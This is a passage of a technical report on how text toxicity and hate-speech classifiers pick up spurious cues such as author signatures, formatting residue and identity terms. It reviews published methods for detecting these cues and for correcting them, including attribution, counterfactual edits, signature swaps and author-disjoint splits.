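A cue can still be hard to spot in the ranking, especially if it consists of several tokens. Suppose every leftover signature contains a nickname plus the words "talk", "oct" and "utc", and these four tokens always occur together. Only the sum of their weights then affects the prediction. Logistic regression is usually trained with a penalty on the squared weights (L2 regularisation), which is smallest when the total is split equally among the tokens. If the total is 2.4, each token gets 0.6, and a swear word with a weight of 1 ranks above all of them.

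Other methods distort the list differently. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is the same however the four tokens share the total, so the algorithm may keep one token and drop the other three. Naive Bayes treats every token as separate evidence, so each one gets the full weight and the signature is counted four times. It therefore helps to check which top terms occur in the same posts and add up their weights.

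A term's influence also depends on how often it appears. A term with a modest weight that appears in a quarter of posts can change more predictions than one with a large weight that appears twice. Repeated posts inflate the counts of every word in them. Ramponi and Tonelli found some tweets more than 100 times in their Twitter data, and a hundred copies of one hateful tweet would have made up about 2.5% of the hateful class. They also found posts that were identical except for their links, so they replaced links with a placeholder before removing duplicates.

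For author cues, I would expect the most useful addition to be a simple one: the number of different people who used each term.

In the invented dataset described at the beginning of this report, the signature appears in 32 posts by one author, which would be a warning even to someone who didn't recognise the nickname.

### Comparing several platforms

If a term predicts hate on one platform but not on others, it may be a product of that platform. Ramponi and Tonelli turned this idea into a score. They calculated each token's PMI with the hateful class on each of their four platforms, set negative values to zero, and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. They then took a logarithm to reduce the gap between high and low values, and averaged over the platforms. (The formula in the paper takes the logarithm of the rescaled value itself, which would make every score zero or negative. Since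 the paper also mentions scores of 0.33 and above, the code probably adds 1 first.)

Averaging scores across platforms lowers the ranking of tokens like "RT". This helps find words that are associated with hate everywhere, but is less useful for finding formatting residue. A token that gets the maximum score on one platform and zero on the other three averages 0.25. The 200 tokens that Ramponi and Tonelli chose for manual annotation all scored at least 0.33, so they could not include a cue confined to one platform. This may be why neither "rt" nor "[user]" is on their final list of spurious tokens, although the paper uses "RT" as an example of one. To find residue, it would be better to examine the tokens whose scores fall most when the other platforms are included.

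*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied a related idea to classifiers of malicious prompts. It checked whether each feature kept its weight when one dataset was left out of training, and found that 28% to 44% of the top features depended on particular datasets.

The score only ranks tokens, so people still have to decide which ones are spurious. The two annotators saw five example posts for each token but still disagreed often enough that their initial kappa was 0.69. Discussion did not settle every case.

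They agreed on 122 spurious tokens. Of these, 40 were identity terms and another 33 were fragments such as "##ing", which BERT's tokenizer produces when it splits a word outside its vocabulary. Even the agreed decisions are debatable, since "racist" and "kill" count as genuine signs of hate speech while "racism" and "murdered" count as spurious.

### Training a classifier to sort the words

Wang and Culotta tried to automate part of this judgement. They considered whether a sentence's label would change if one word were replaced and the rest stayed the same, and looked for real sentences that came close to this comparison.

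For each sentence containing the word, the program takes up to five words on either side and uses BERT to find the most similar context around a different word. For example, it matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive review, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. It also matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin", both from positive reviews. The word's estimated treatment effect is the average difference between the labels in each matched pair, with one class counted as 1 and the other as −1. It should be large for "refreshing" and close to zero for "Spielberg".

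This works for "Spielberg" because the surrounding words often reveal the reviewer's opinion, but the words next to a signature may reveal very little. In the invented dataset, 30 of the 32 posts with the signature are disruptive, so their average label is 0.875. If the matching contexts come from other people's posts, half of them disruptive, the average label of the matches is zero. The estimated effect is then 0.875, nearly as high as the 1.0 for the swear word, because the calculation controls for the neighbouring words but not for the author.

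Fortunately, the treatment effect is only one of the inputs. Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier on words that people had labelled spurious or genuine, and also gave it the word's original weight and several measures of how close the matches were. Its AUC was 0.82 for the comments and 0.69 for the tweets. When they trained it on one of these datasets and tested it on the other, the AUC was 0.73 for the comments and 0.74 for the tweets. (The paper's text says that this made the result for tweets worse, but its table shows an improvement.)

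This classifier rated "edkrassen" the word most likely to be spurious in the toxic tweets. It looks like a username, but it isn't clear whether this person wrote toxic tweets or received them. The name may have received this rating because it had no close matches. In the version for film reviews, close matches were a strong sign that a word was genuine. But a rare insult may have no close matches either, and Wang and Culotta found that many of the errors involved words with too few examples.

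### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so no single weight captures that effect. Feature attribution scores how much each token in a particular post contributes to the prediction. Instance attribution ranks the training examples by their influence on the prediction. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues combined the two in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). Their method finds the most influential training examples and then highlights the tokens that made them influential.

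Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick". The combined method might find the training example "shut up!" and highlight its exclamation mark. One example is weak evidence, so the researchers repeat this for many posts and count which tokens the method highlights most often. They then change those tokens in new posts to check whether the predictions change.

One test of this used BERT and 5,000 of the Davidson tweets. Reading the influential training tweets revealed nothing obviously wrong. The researchers also counted the most important tokens in misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a hate speech lexicon. Feature attribution returned a full stop, "you", "@", "the", a colon and "&". The combined method returned "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

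Replacing "@" with a mask changed 10.5% of the predictions for tweets that contained it. The figure was 11.1% for the colon, 7.6% for the exclamation mark and 7.1% for "&", compared with an average of 1.8% for a random token. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call this a punctuation artifact. Some of the effect could come from leftover formatting, since retweet markers contain "@" and a colon, and HTML codes begin with "&".

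The 1.8% average for masking random words may not be a fair baseline. Masking "the" changed 12.7% of predictions and masking "you" changed 13.6%. Random masking would often hit such common words, so it is odd that its average is so low. The researchers may have masked every "the" in a tweet at once, or used different tweets for the two measurements.

They also tested the method on a known cue, numerical ratings such as "8/10" in film reviews. Feature attribution put a number among the five most important tokens for 64% or 78% of the reviews, depending on the technique. The combined method did so for between 48% and 99%, depending on the version, but a researcher looking for an unknown cue would not know which version to choose.

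In a small user study, researchers planted words in film reviews that predicted the label, and nine graduate students looked for them. Each student used all three methods, with a different type of planted word for each, and could also test new sentences on the model.

| Method | Planted words identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Influential training examples | 3.7% | 8.0 minutes |
| Highlighted words in the review | 31.6% | 8.2 minutes |
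| Highlighted words in influential training examples | 47.0% | 10.1 minutes |

Most students who saw only whole training examples gave up early. The advantage of the combined method over ordinary highlighting is less certain, because each figure comes from only nine sessions. Even with the best method, the students missed more than half of the planted words, although they knew there was something to find.

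Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the main weakness of their approach is that it needs a good validation set, the posts on which the researcher examines the model's predictions. In the case study on tweets, they concentrated on errors. But under a random split, a signature mostly produces correct predictions, so it will rarely appear among the errors. The validation set should therefore include posts for which the cue fails, such as posts by other authors or from another platform.

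Attribution methods can also contradict one another. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to the same film review and BERT model. One ranked the token "eastwood" as the most important, two ranked it lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. To find out which methods to trust, the researchers planted artificial cues in film reviews and Wikipedia comments and confirmed that the models had learned them. Some of the most popular settings for these methods did poorly even on simple cues, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT.

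### Looking inside the network

Another approach is to examine how training changes the network's representation of a word. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares each word's nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar representations, before and after training. This requires only one labelled dataset and the original language model, whereas Ramponi and Tonelli needed data from several platforms.

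In one experiment, the researchers selected Civil Comments posts so that every comment containing "people" was toxic. Before training, the nearest neighbours of "people" included "women", "things" and "money", but after training they were mostly insults and swear words. The researchers then scored each word by how much the predicted toxicity of its 100 nearest neighbours had changed. "People" scored 28.7 in the manipulated data and 2.8 in an ordinary sample.

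The same shift happened without manipulation. Before training, "Canada" was close to "Spain" and "Australia", but afterwards its neighbours included "hypocrisy", "ridiculous" and "idiots". In this dataset, 94% of the comments mentioning Canada were toxic. However, human annotators confirmed only half of the ten highest-scoring words as spurious, and 43% of the top 50. One reason may be that the researchers had no unbiased model to measure the neighbours' toxicity, so they had to use the potentially biased one.

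The method could also have trouble with placeholders. If developers add "[user]" to the vocabulary as a new token, the original model has no learned representation of it, so its neighbours before training are meaningless.

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) returned to inspecting weights, but left few enough for a person to read. A network's last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs are hundreds of internal features instead of words. They kept those features and trained a new last layer with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A toxicity classifier needed fewer than ten features per class, and its accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 82.5%.

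Reading the largest weights in the original layer would have been misleading. With only its top five features, the original classifier was right 55.4% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the new one reached 82.3% with five features.

Wong and colleagues made a word cloud for each feature from the words that activated it most. In a toxicity model known to be biased, identity terms made up 27% of the clouds for features that pointed towards toxicity. In a version that other researchers had trained to remove this bias, identity terms no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the clouds for features that pointed towards harmlessness.

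Adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences made the debiased model call 74.4% of them harmless with the new last layer and 62.2% with the original one. The changes in score may have been small, though. In the paper's three examples, the score starts at 0.51 or 0.52 and drops by 0.03 to 0.06, enough to cross the threshold of 0.5. Adding a neutral word such as "Tuesday" instead would show how much of the effect comes from the identity term.

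Sparse autoencoders produce even more detailed lists. These networks break a model's internal representation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses such features directly, so a researcher can trace each positive prediction to a feature, a layer and a token.

Feature inspection isn't always necessary to find these cues. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one feature separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers found that ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. An ordinary logistic regression on the model's internal representation also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it could have led them to the same formatting difference.

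### Unfamiliar cues and writing style

All of these methods depend on somebody recognising the cue. "Utc" looks suspicious to someone who knows what a Wikipedia signature looks like, but others might take it for an abbreviation used in the discussion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this problem with image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked 200 people to judge whether a classifier of dog breeds was reliable enough to use, and warned only some of them about possible spurious cues. None of the three explanation methods helped the people who had not been warned.

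In separate tests, attribution sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it did not. These results may not fully apply to text, where a reader can see the highlighted word. Even in text, though, a strange token at the top of a list is only a reason to investigate whether the model relies on it.

Lists of single tokens also miss most of a writing style. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about word position from a dozen highlighted words. Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK automates the search for broader patterns, such as any mention of religion, but an author's habits may not form a pattern that is easy to name.

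Suppose an author's habits involve forty common words, each with a weight of 0.06. Together they add 2.4 to the score, as much as the four signature tokens did, but none of them would appear near the top of the list. An author-disjoint split could still reveal the problem, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the words.

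## How can a test show that a model relies on a cue?

To test whether a classifier relies on a cue, a researcher can make a counterfactual edit, which changes the cue and leaves the rest of the post alone, and then check whether the prediction changes. An author-disjoint split can show that a classifier does worse on authors who weren't in its training data, but not which feature of their posts is responsible. Probes show only what information a model holds, not whether it uses that information to make predictions.

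A linear classifier that adds up word counts is easy to test, because deleting a word changes the score by exactly that word's weight. In a neural network, a cue that correlates strongly with the label may have no effect. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same collection of sentence pairs and found a cue that only BERT relied on. In this pattern, the first sentence contains a word such as "is" or "there" and the second contains "no" or "none", which multiplies the odds of the label "contradiction" by about 5.4. Rewriting the pairs to remove the pattern lowered BERT's probability of "contradiction" by about 7 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

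### Proposing and filtering patterns

Their program, UNMASK, first looks for correlations in the data and then tests whether a model uses them. For toxicity, they drew 5,000 comments, balanced between toxic and harmless, from the Civil Comments training data. The language model GPT-4o read them in small batches, without the labels, and proposed recurring surface patterns, each written as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. One rule from their film-review experiment, for example, returns true if a review contains "laughable", "stupid" or "crap". A program can apply such a rule to every post and later use it to confirm that an edit has removed the pattern.

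GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns, of which 506 remained after the program removed near-duplicates. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each rule against the posts it was based on and sent faulty ones back for rewriting, which left 418. Merging patterns that had similar descriptions and matched many of the same posts reduced the list to 223.

For each of the 223 patterns, UNMASK counts the toxic and harmless posts with and without the pattern. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of counts at least this lopsided if the pattern and the label were unrelated. About 11 patterns would pass at the 5% level by chance, so UNMASK uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to tighten the cut-off until, on average, no more than 5% of the patterns that pass are false discoveries. A pattern must also raise the odds of its label by at least half. UNMASK repeats the test on the 30% of posts it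 had held back and drops the patterns that fail. From those that remain, it picks ten based on how strong, common and precise they are, avoiding patterns that usually occur together.

These filters screen out chance associations but not author cues. In the invented dataset from the first section, Fisher's test would give a p-value below one in a million for the signature and about 0.007 for the swear word. The signature would probably pass the retest too, because the held-back posts include some by the same editor.

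GPT-4o might never propose the signature, though, because it is instructed to look for patterns that appear in at least a few posts of a batch. With 40 posts per batch, a signature found in 1% of posts would appear in three or more posts in only about one batch in 130.

### Editing the posts

Before editing anything, UNMASK checks whether the model labels harmless posts that match a pattern as toxic significantly more often than posts without the pattern. Patterns that pass this check go on to the next stage. All ten toxicity patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa. Passing doesn't prove that the model relies on the pattern, because harmless posts that contain a lot of "you", for example, may also be angrier in other ways.

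GPT-4o then rewrites matching posts, changing as little as possible. The program runs the rule to confirm that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B judges whether the post still deserves its label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again. For each accepted edit, the effect is

Δp = p(toxic | edited post) − p(toxic | original post).

If the probability falls from 0.85 to 0.45, Δp is −0.40, or −40 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava call a pattern exploited if the probability drops by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired t-test, which compares each post with its own edited version, gives a p-value below 0.01.

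| Pattern removed | Average Δp, BERT | Average Δp, RoBERTa | Passed a stricter check on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven patterns about race, religion, sexual orientation or social issues | −43.0 to −52.1 points | −42.6 to −51.0 points | Yes, all seven |
| Frequent "you" | −39.7 | −40.1 | Yes |
| Interjections | −24.3 | −28.4 | No |
| Derogatory terms such as "idiot" | −66.8 | −65.6 | Yes |

Both models exploited all ten patterns by this standard. Of the seven in the first row, six contain identity terms for groups that the dataset's annotations cover, and the seventh concerns issues such as racism and sexism. The annotations don't cover the other three patterns, so a researcher who checked only the annotated groups would have missed them.

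Scores can drop this much only if they start high, so the models must have rated many of the posts toxic before they were edited. The table therefore shows how much the scores of such posts depend on the pattern, but not how many harmless posts the models flag because of it.

A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted toxicity edits and found that 49 had kept their label, but the sample included only five edits per pattern.

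### What a result of zero means

UNMASK found equally promising patterns in two collections of film reviews. These patterns were made up of words such as "terrible" and "brilliant", and raised the odds of their label about fivefold on average. Thirteen of the twenty patterns matched enough reviews to test, and BERT relied on none of them. GPT-4o's edits lowered the probability BERT gave the label by an average of 0.3 points in one collection and 0.7 in the other. This control used one model and one training run, but it suggests that rewriting a text with GPT-4o is not enough to cause a large drop.

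Ravuru and Srivastava expected a result of zero because sentiment words express what the label measures. This reason is slightly odd, since a good classifier should treat "terrible" as evidence of a bad review. A more likely explanation is that the edits had to keep a negative review negative. GPT-4o therefore had to express the same opinion in other words, and BERT could classify the review from those too. If so, BERT didn't depend on the original words, but it may still have used them.

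The same reasoning should apply to insults. "Idiot" expresses hostility much as "terrible" expresses dislike, and Wang and Culotta's word classifier rated "idiot" and "stupid" the most genuine signs of toxicity in online comments. Yet removing derogatory terms produced the largest drop in the experiment. Perhaps the edited posts were milder than the originals, or perhaps the models miss hostility expressed without a familiar insult. Neither explanation makes "idiot" a spurious cue. The edits measure only whether a prediction depends on a pattern, so they can't establish whether that dependence is justified.

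A negative result can also mean that there were too few edits. Ravuru and Srivastava had only 27 edited sentence pairs for the pattern with the highest odds ratio (about 10), which combined a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. Neither network met the standard for exploiting it. The average drop was 7.4 points, nearly the same as the 7.9 for negation words in general, which easily met the standard with 421 pairs. With the same average and spread, 421 pairs would have been enough for this pattern too. Ravuru and Srivastava present the result as evidence that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance, but the difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better evidence for that.

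### Removing one pattern at a time

When a post matched several patterns, GPT-4o tried to remove them all together, and the resulting drop in score counted in full for each one. Suppose a post scores 0.90. Removing "idiot" alone would lower the score to 0.35, removing the repeated "you" alone would lower it to 0.85, and removing both would lower it to 0.30. A drop of 0.60 would then be recorded for each pattern, although removing "you" alone would lower the score by only 0.05.

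The identity patterns show signs of this problem. Four of the seven include "black" and "white", so a post containing either word can match all four, and a single edit then counts toward each. As expected from this overlap, their drops are similar, all between 45 and 52 points.

Ideally, an edit changes only one concept, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends for image models. In one of its examples, a program altered a photograph until the output of a smile classifier changed. The program made a watermark more opaque but did not change the mouth, which suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark.

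Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter check on the toxicity data, using GPT-4o to remove one pattern while keeping the others. On BERT, only the interjections failed (p = 0.068), and they used the other nine patterns as the basis for retraining the model. So frequent "you" affects BERT's predictions by itself. But the paper doesn't report the size of the single-pattern effects. If the 3-point minimum also applied here, the effect of "you" alone could be between 3 and about 40 points.

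An edit meant to change one pattern can change others too. In *RATE*, a study of reward models (which score chatbots' answers), Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. They therefore rewrite the text twice. To measure the effect of "you", a researcher would have GPT-4o remove the word from a post and then put it back, and would compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have corrected spelling, so the correction cancels out.

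This works only if the side effects are the same in both directions and don't interact with the word being tested. That is doubtful for "you", because GPT-4o might soften a post when it removes the word but not sharpen it again when it puts the word back.

### Is "you" a spurious cue?

Removing "you" can also remove a real personal attack. Suppose an edit turns "You are a liar and you know it" into "That is a lie". Nine out of ten people might call the first version toxic, while six out of ten might call the second toxic. The majority label stays the same, so the edit passes the check, but a good classifier should give the second version a lower score. Some of the 40 points may therefore be a correct response to a milder post.

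Whether "you" is spurious depends partly on the definition. Under the broad definition in the first section, any word that predicts the label is spurious, even "idiot". *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes a narrower definition, under which a correlation is spurious only if there is no direct causal connection behind it.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a more useful distinction based on two probabilities:

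- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if another suitable word replaced the one in question.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would produce the label.

A film director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, and a sentiment classifier should ignore it. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, because removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning, but low on sufficiency. A classifier has to use "not" but shouldn't decide on that word alone.

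At least when the label is meant to capture personal attacks, "you" is more like "not" than like a director's name, because it can affect the correct label. Replacing "you are" with "this article is" in "You are a disgrace" means the sentence is no longer a personal attack, although adding "you" to a polite post doesn't turn it into one. Joshi and colleagues point out that removing such a word can't show that a model relies on it too much, because the prediction is supposed to change.

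A better test keeps a word such as "you" and varies the rest of the post. A model that flags many posts like "Thank you, you were right about the date" is giving "you" too much weight. UNMASK's screening stage is closer to this test than its edits are. In that stage, both models labeled harmless posts with frequent "you" toxic more often than the comparison posts, although the paper doesn't report by how much.

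The result also depends on how researchers choose the harmless examples. Joshi and colleagues tested a version of RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from an ordinary dataset and 56.2% of those from a purpose-built test set, which also used grammar that was rare in training. In a test of whether a classifier relies on the word "you", harmless posts from real discussions would be safer than invented ones.

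Another approach is to compare a word's effect on the model's predictions with its effect on human labels. Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, argue that the two should be equal, and that the effect on human labels may be more than zero. They estimated this effect for several words in Civil Comments. Their method gives more weight to posts where a word appears in an unusual context, so that the effect of its usual context isn't mistaken for its own.

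In their data, 58% of the posts containing "you're" were toxic, but the word's estimated effect on the label was only about 2 percentage points. When they planted a word with a known effect, their BERT-based estimates were off by up to about 3 points, so the effect of "you're" may be close to zero. The estimated effect was about 6 points for "hate", 15 for "racist" and 22 for "gay". They take the last figure as a possible sign of bias among the annotators, so matching the human labels isn't always the right goal.

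If people react as little to frequent "you" as they do to a single "you're", a model whose score falls by close to 40 points when the frequent "you" is removed is overreacting to it. The comparison is rough because one "you're" is less confrontational than a post full of "you", and the 40 points include the effect of removing other patterns.

In Wikipedia deletion discussions, Ruster also found "you" more than twice as often in disruptive posts as in constructive ones, which suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Civil Comments.

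*Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) compared the opening comments of Wikipedia conversations that later turned into personal attacks with those of conversations that stayed on track. Sentences beginning with "you" were significantly more common in the first group. In these conversations, "you" seems to have been an early sign of confrontation, even though it isn't an insult.

Neither Wikipedia study edited posts to test whether "you" changed a prediction. But the association appears in datasets built in different ways and has a plausible explanation, so "you" is better described as a real clue that a model can overuse. Deleting the word, as one would delete a leftover time stamp, would make it harder to distinguish an attack on a person from criticism of an article.

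### Swapping signatures

A signature is easier to test, because changing who signed a post normally doesn't change whether the post is an attack. (A nickname that is itself an insult would be an exception.)

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) ran a similar test on the names of people mentioned in posts. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, they took 1,000 comments from each of four sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69. Changing the name could change the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic, depending on the threshold.

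Prabhakaran and colleagues warn that a name sometimes carries meaning that a model should use, as when a comment compares someone to Hitler or Gandhi. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (2024) applies a similar swap to tweets, using common names from different countries. *What is in a name?* (2025) found that changing only the personal names in book plots noticeably changed the text's numerical representation in every model tested. Since almost any name may have some effect, a signature test needs unfamiliar signatures as a baseline.

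Suppose a researcher takes 500 harmless and 500 disruptive posts by people who aren't in the training data, and removes their signatures. The researcher then chooses 20 editors whose training posts were mostly disruptive and 20 whose posts were mostly constructive, and invents 20 new nicknames. All 60 signatures get the same format and the same date, and a program attaches each of them to every post in turn. For each signature, the researcher calculates

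effect = average over all posts of [score with this signature − average score of the same post with the new signatures].

The classifier relies on signatures if the disruptive editors' signatures raise the scores, the constructive editors' signatures lower them, and both groups differ clearly from the 20 new signatures. The test should compare groups of signatures, not thousands of posts. Testing one signature on 1,000 posts gives a precise result for one editor but doesn't show whether the classifier treats other editors the same way.

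Two further checks would rule out other explanations. The first is to score the posts without any signature. If adding any signature, including a new one, raises the score by about the same amount, the classifier is reacting to the format and not to the person. The second check is needed because a nickname such as "TrollHunter" might raise the score just by containing the word "troll". It involves training another copy of the classifier after shuffling the signatures randomly among the training posts. If the effect disappears in that copy, it came from the editors' records and not from the meaning of their nicknames.

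The choice of posts also affects the test's result. In the naive Bayes example from the first section, the signature multiplies the odds that a post is disruptive by 31/3, or about 10.3, while an unknown nickname has no effect.

| Probability with a new signature | Probability with the disruptive editor's signature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | +8.5 points |
| 10% | 53.4% | +43.4 points |
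| 50% | 91.2% | +41.2 points |
| 90% | 98.9% | +8.9 points |

The classifier gives the signature the same weight in every row, but the probability changes five times as much for some posts as for others. If nearly all the test posts are obviously harmless or obviously disruptive, the average change will be small even if the classifier relies heavily on the signature. Log odds are therefore a better measure of the effect, which is 2.34 in every row on that scale.

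The researcher should also count how many harmless posts cross the threshold for flagging because of the signature alone. If the threshold is 50%, a post that originally scored 1% stays below it with the disruptive editor's signature, but one that originally scored 10% gets flagged.

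## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

If swapping signatures changes a classifier's predictions, the easiest remedy is to remove the signatures and retrain it. Other cues can't be removed so easily, because nobody can delete an author's favourite topics, and deleting a word like "gay" can make a post unreadable. For these cues, researchers have changed which posts they train on, the text of the posts or the training method. Most of their tests concern identity terms, so there is much less evidence about how these methods work on author and formatting cues.

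| Remedy or check | What it changes | Cues in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing signatures and markup | Text | Signatures, with no before-and-after comparison |
| Capping posts per author | Training data | Author cues, together with other changes |
| Adding harmless posts that contain the cue | Training data | Identity terms |
| Author-disjoint splits | Evaluation only | Author cues |
| Tests on later posts or another dataset | Evaluation only | Several kinds at once |
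| Deleting or masking words | Training text | Identity terms and other words, but no formatting tokens |
| Retraining the last layer | Model | Mostly identity terms |
| Data filtering and debiased training | Training data or model | Identity terms, swear words and dialect |
| Rewriting posts with AgnoSpeech | Text | Author cues |

### Cleaning and rebalancing the data

Ruster's patterns missed many customised signatures because a pattern matches only the signature formats it was written for. Using the platform's own records avoids this problem. Wikipedia stores the username and time of every edit separately from the text, so a program can look these up, then search the post for a link to that user's page and a time close to the recorded one, whatever colours and symbols surround them.

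Ruster used such records to exclude SineBot, a program that signs posts for people who forget, along with other accounts whose names end in "Bot". He also left out people who edited without logging in, because several of them can share an IP address. Any remedy that counts posts per author needs a similar rule.

Ruster found templates by grouping identical posts and counting them, and the same approach could also catch unusual signatures. A program would compare the endings of each editor's posts and remove any ending that appears in most of them but in nobody else's. This wouldn't work for someone with three posts, but a small group of regulars wrote most of the posts, and a classifier is most likely to learn their signatures. How much any of this improves a classifier is unknown, because Ruster removed signatures from all his data and had nothing to compare the result with.

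Duplicates should be removed after cleaning, because two posts that say "delete as per nom" under different signatures become identical only once the signatures are gone. Ramponi and Tonelli followed this order and complain that most papers don't mention which order they used.

Capping the number of posts per author can reduce even cues that nobody has identified. Wiegand and colleagues suggest such a cap, and Arango and colleagues tried a limit of 250 tweets per user in each class. Their dataset shrank from 14,949 tweets to 5,576 and lost 69% of its hateful tweets. One account still dominated the racist tweets. By their figures, it had written 96% of the original 1,851, so the cap would have left 250 of its tweets and about 74 by everyone else. Limiting each author's *share* of a class would prevent this, but here it would leave almost no racist tweets to learn from.

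Adding hateful tweets from the Davidson data made up for part of the loss and raised F1 for hateful SemEval tweets, but it also made both classifiers wrongly flag most of the harmless SemEval tweets. The share flagged rose from 4.1% to 57.6% for one classifier and from 6.5% to 67.5% for the other. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 51.7% and 55.5%, below the 58% that would come from labeling every tweet harmless.

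The cap may not be the cause, because the added tweets were all hateful and raised the hateful share of the training data from 32% to 42%. Anyone who replaces the posts removed by the cap with posts from new authors should therefore include harmless ones too.

Another option is to add harmless posts that contain the cue. For the Waseem and Hovy data, Wiegand and colleagues propose collecting random tweets that mention "football", "sport", "announcer" or "commentator", since few random tweets are sexist. They did not retrain a classifier on such data, and they warn that other biased words would remain. Earlier researchers used the same approach for identity terms.

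If the cue is a signature, the extra harmless posts have to come from the person who uses it. In the invented dataset, replacing 28 other constructive posts with constructive posts by the editor would put the signature in 30 posts of each class. Its naive Bayes weight would then be ln(31/31), or zero. This would also make the editor's pet phrases less useful as cues, without anyone having to identify them. Ruster's collection would often allow this replacement, because he labelled a blocked user's other posts as constructive. The user's constructive and disruptive posts should come from about the same time, or the classifier may learn dates instead.

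### Splits that expose a cue without removing it

An author-disjoint split lets a team compare remedies by a score that a classifier can't raise by recognising authors. It doesn't change what the classifier learns from its training data. A team can get a low score on new authors, then train the final model on all the data and deploy it even though it still relies on signatures.

Researchers should assign each author to a single fold before copying rare examples or training word representations, because both steps leaked test data in the classifiers that Arango and colleagues examined. Each fold should also have a similar mix of classes, which may be impossible if two or three people wrote most of the posts in one class. Reporting the ordinary random-split score as well shows how much separating authors changes the result. Chaudhry and Lease found a large gap on one dataset and almost none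 on another.

Many published datasets don't identify authors. Arango and colleagues ask dataset creators to disclose at least whether a large portion of the posts come from the same people. Replacing each username with a random number would let researchers split the data by author, though someone might still recognise an author from the text. Ramponi and Tonelli propose publishing an "artifacts statement" with each dataset, listing at least the ten tokens most associated with each class, the class definitions and the cleaning steps. If it also gave the number of authors who used each token, readers could spot a signature without seeing any names.

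Where no author information exists, *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) offers a partial substitute for splitting by author. It groups similar posts using a language model's internal representations, then builds the training and test sets from different groups. Scores fell on both hate speech datasets tested. Such a split may separate some authors by topic, but the same author could still appear in both sets.

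A split by date uses earlier posts for training and later ones for testing, as a platform has to do in practice. It would probably have exposed the problem in Ruster's oldest discussions immediately, because nearly all the constructive posts would have been in the training set and none in the test set. But a split by date doesn't replace an author-disjoint one, because regular contributors post in both periods and so appear in both sets. The strictest test uses later posts by people with no posts in the training data.

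Testing on another dataset checks for reliance on cues that both splits leave in the training and test data, such as a platform's markup. Wiegand and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. On a Twitter dataset sampled almost at random, a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments reached a macro F1 of 85.8%, close to the 87.3% reached by one trained on that Twitter dataset. A classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy data, which also comes from Twitter, reached only 60.9%.

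They conclude that bias caused the high scores on the Waseem and Hovy data. Bias is a likely cause, given the three dominant accounts, but datasets also differ in what they count as abuse and who its targets are. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on tweets representative of one day on Twitter and found very low performance. Detectors did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets matched those in real tweets, and academic datasets had covered political hate too little. A low score on another dataset can therefore mean that the classifier's training data lacked the relevant kind of post, not that the classifier relied on a spurious cue.

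### Deleting and masking words

Ramponi and Tonelli compared two ways of hiding the spurious tokens they had identified. Deletion removes the tokens from the training posts, while masking replaces them all with one new token that never appears in the test posts. Both methods leave the test posts unchanged.

The researchers trained a separate BERT model on each of their four platforms and tested each model on all four. In the table of averages, the false positive rate covers only harmless posts that contain one of the identity terms.

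| Change to the training posts | Macro F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | Macro F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 17.4% | 64.0% | 23.6% |
| Identity terms deleted | 72.0% | 13.3% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 72.3% | 9.1% | 62.0% | 11.8% |
| Other spurious tokens deleted | 72.7% | 18.0% | 63.9% | 25.6% |
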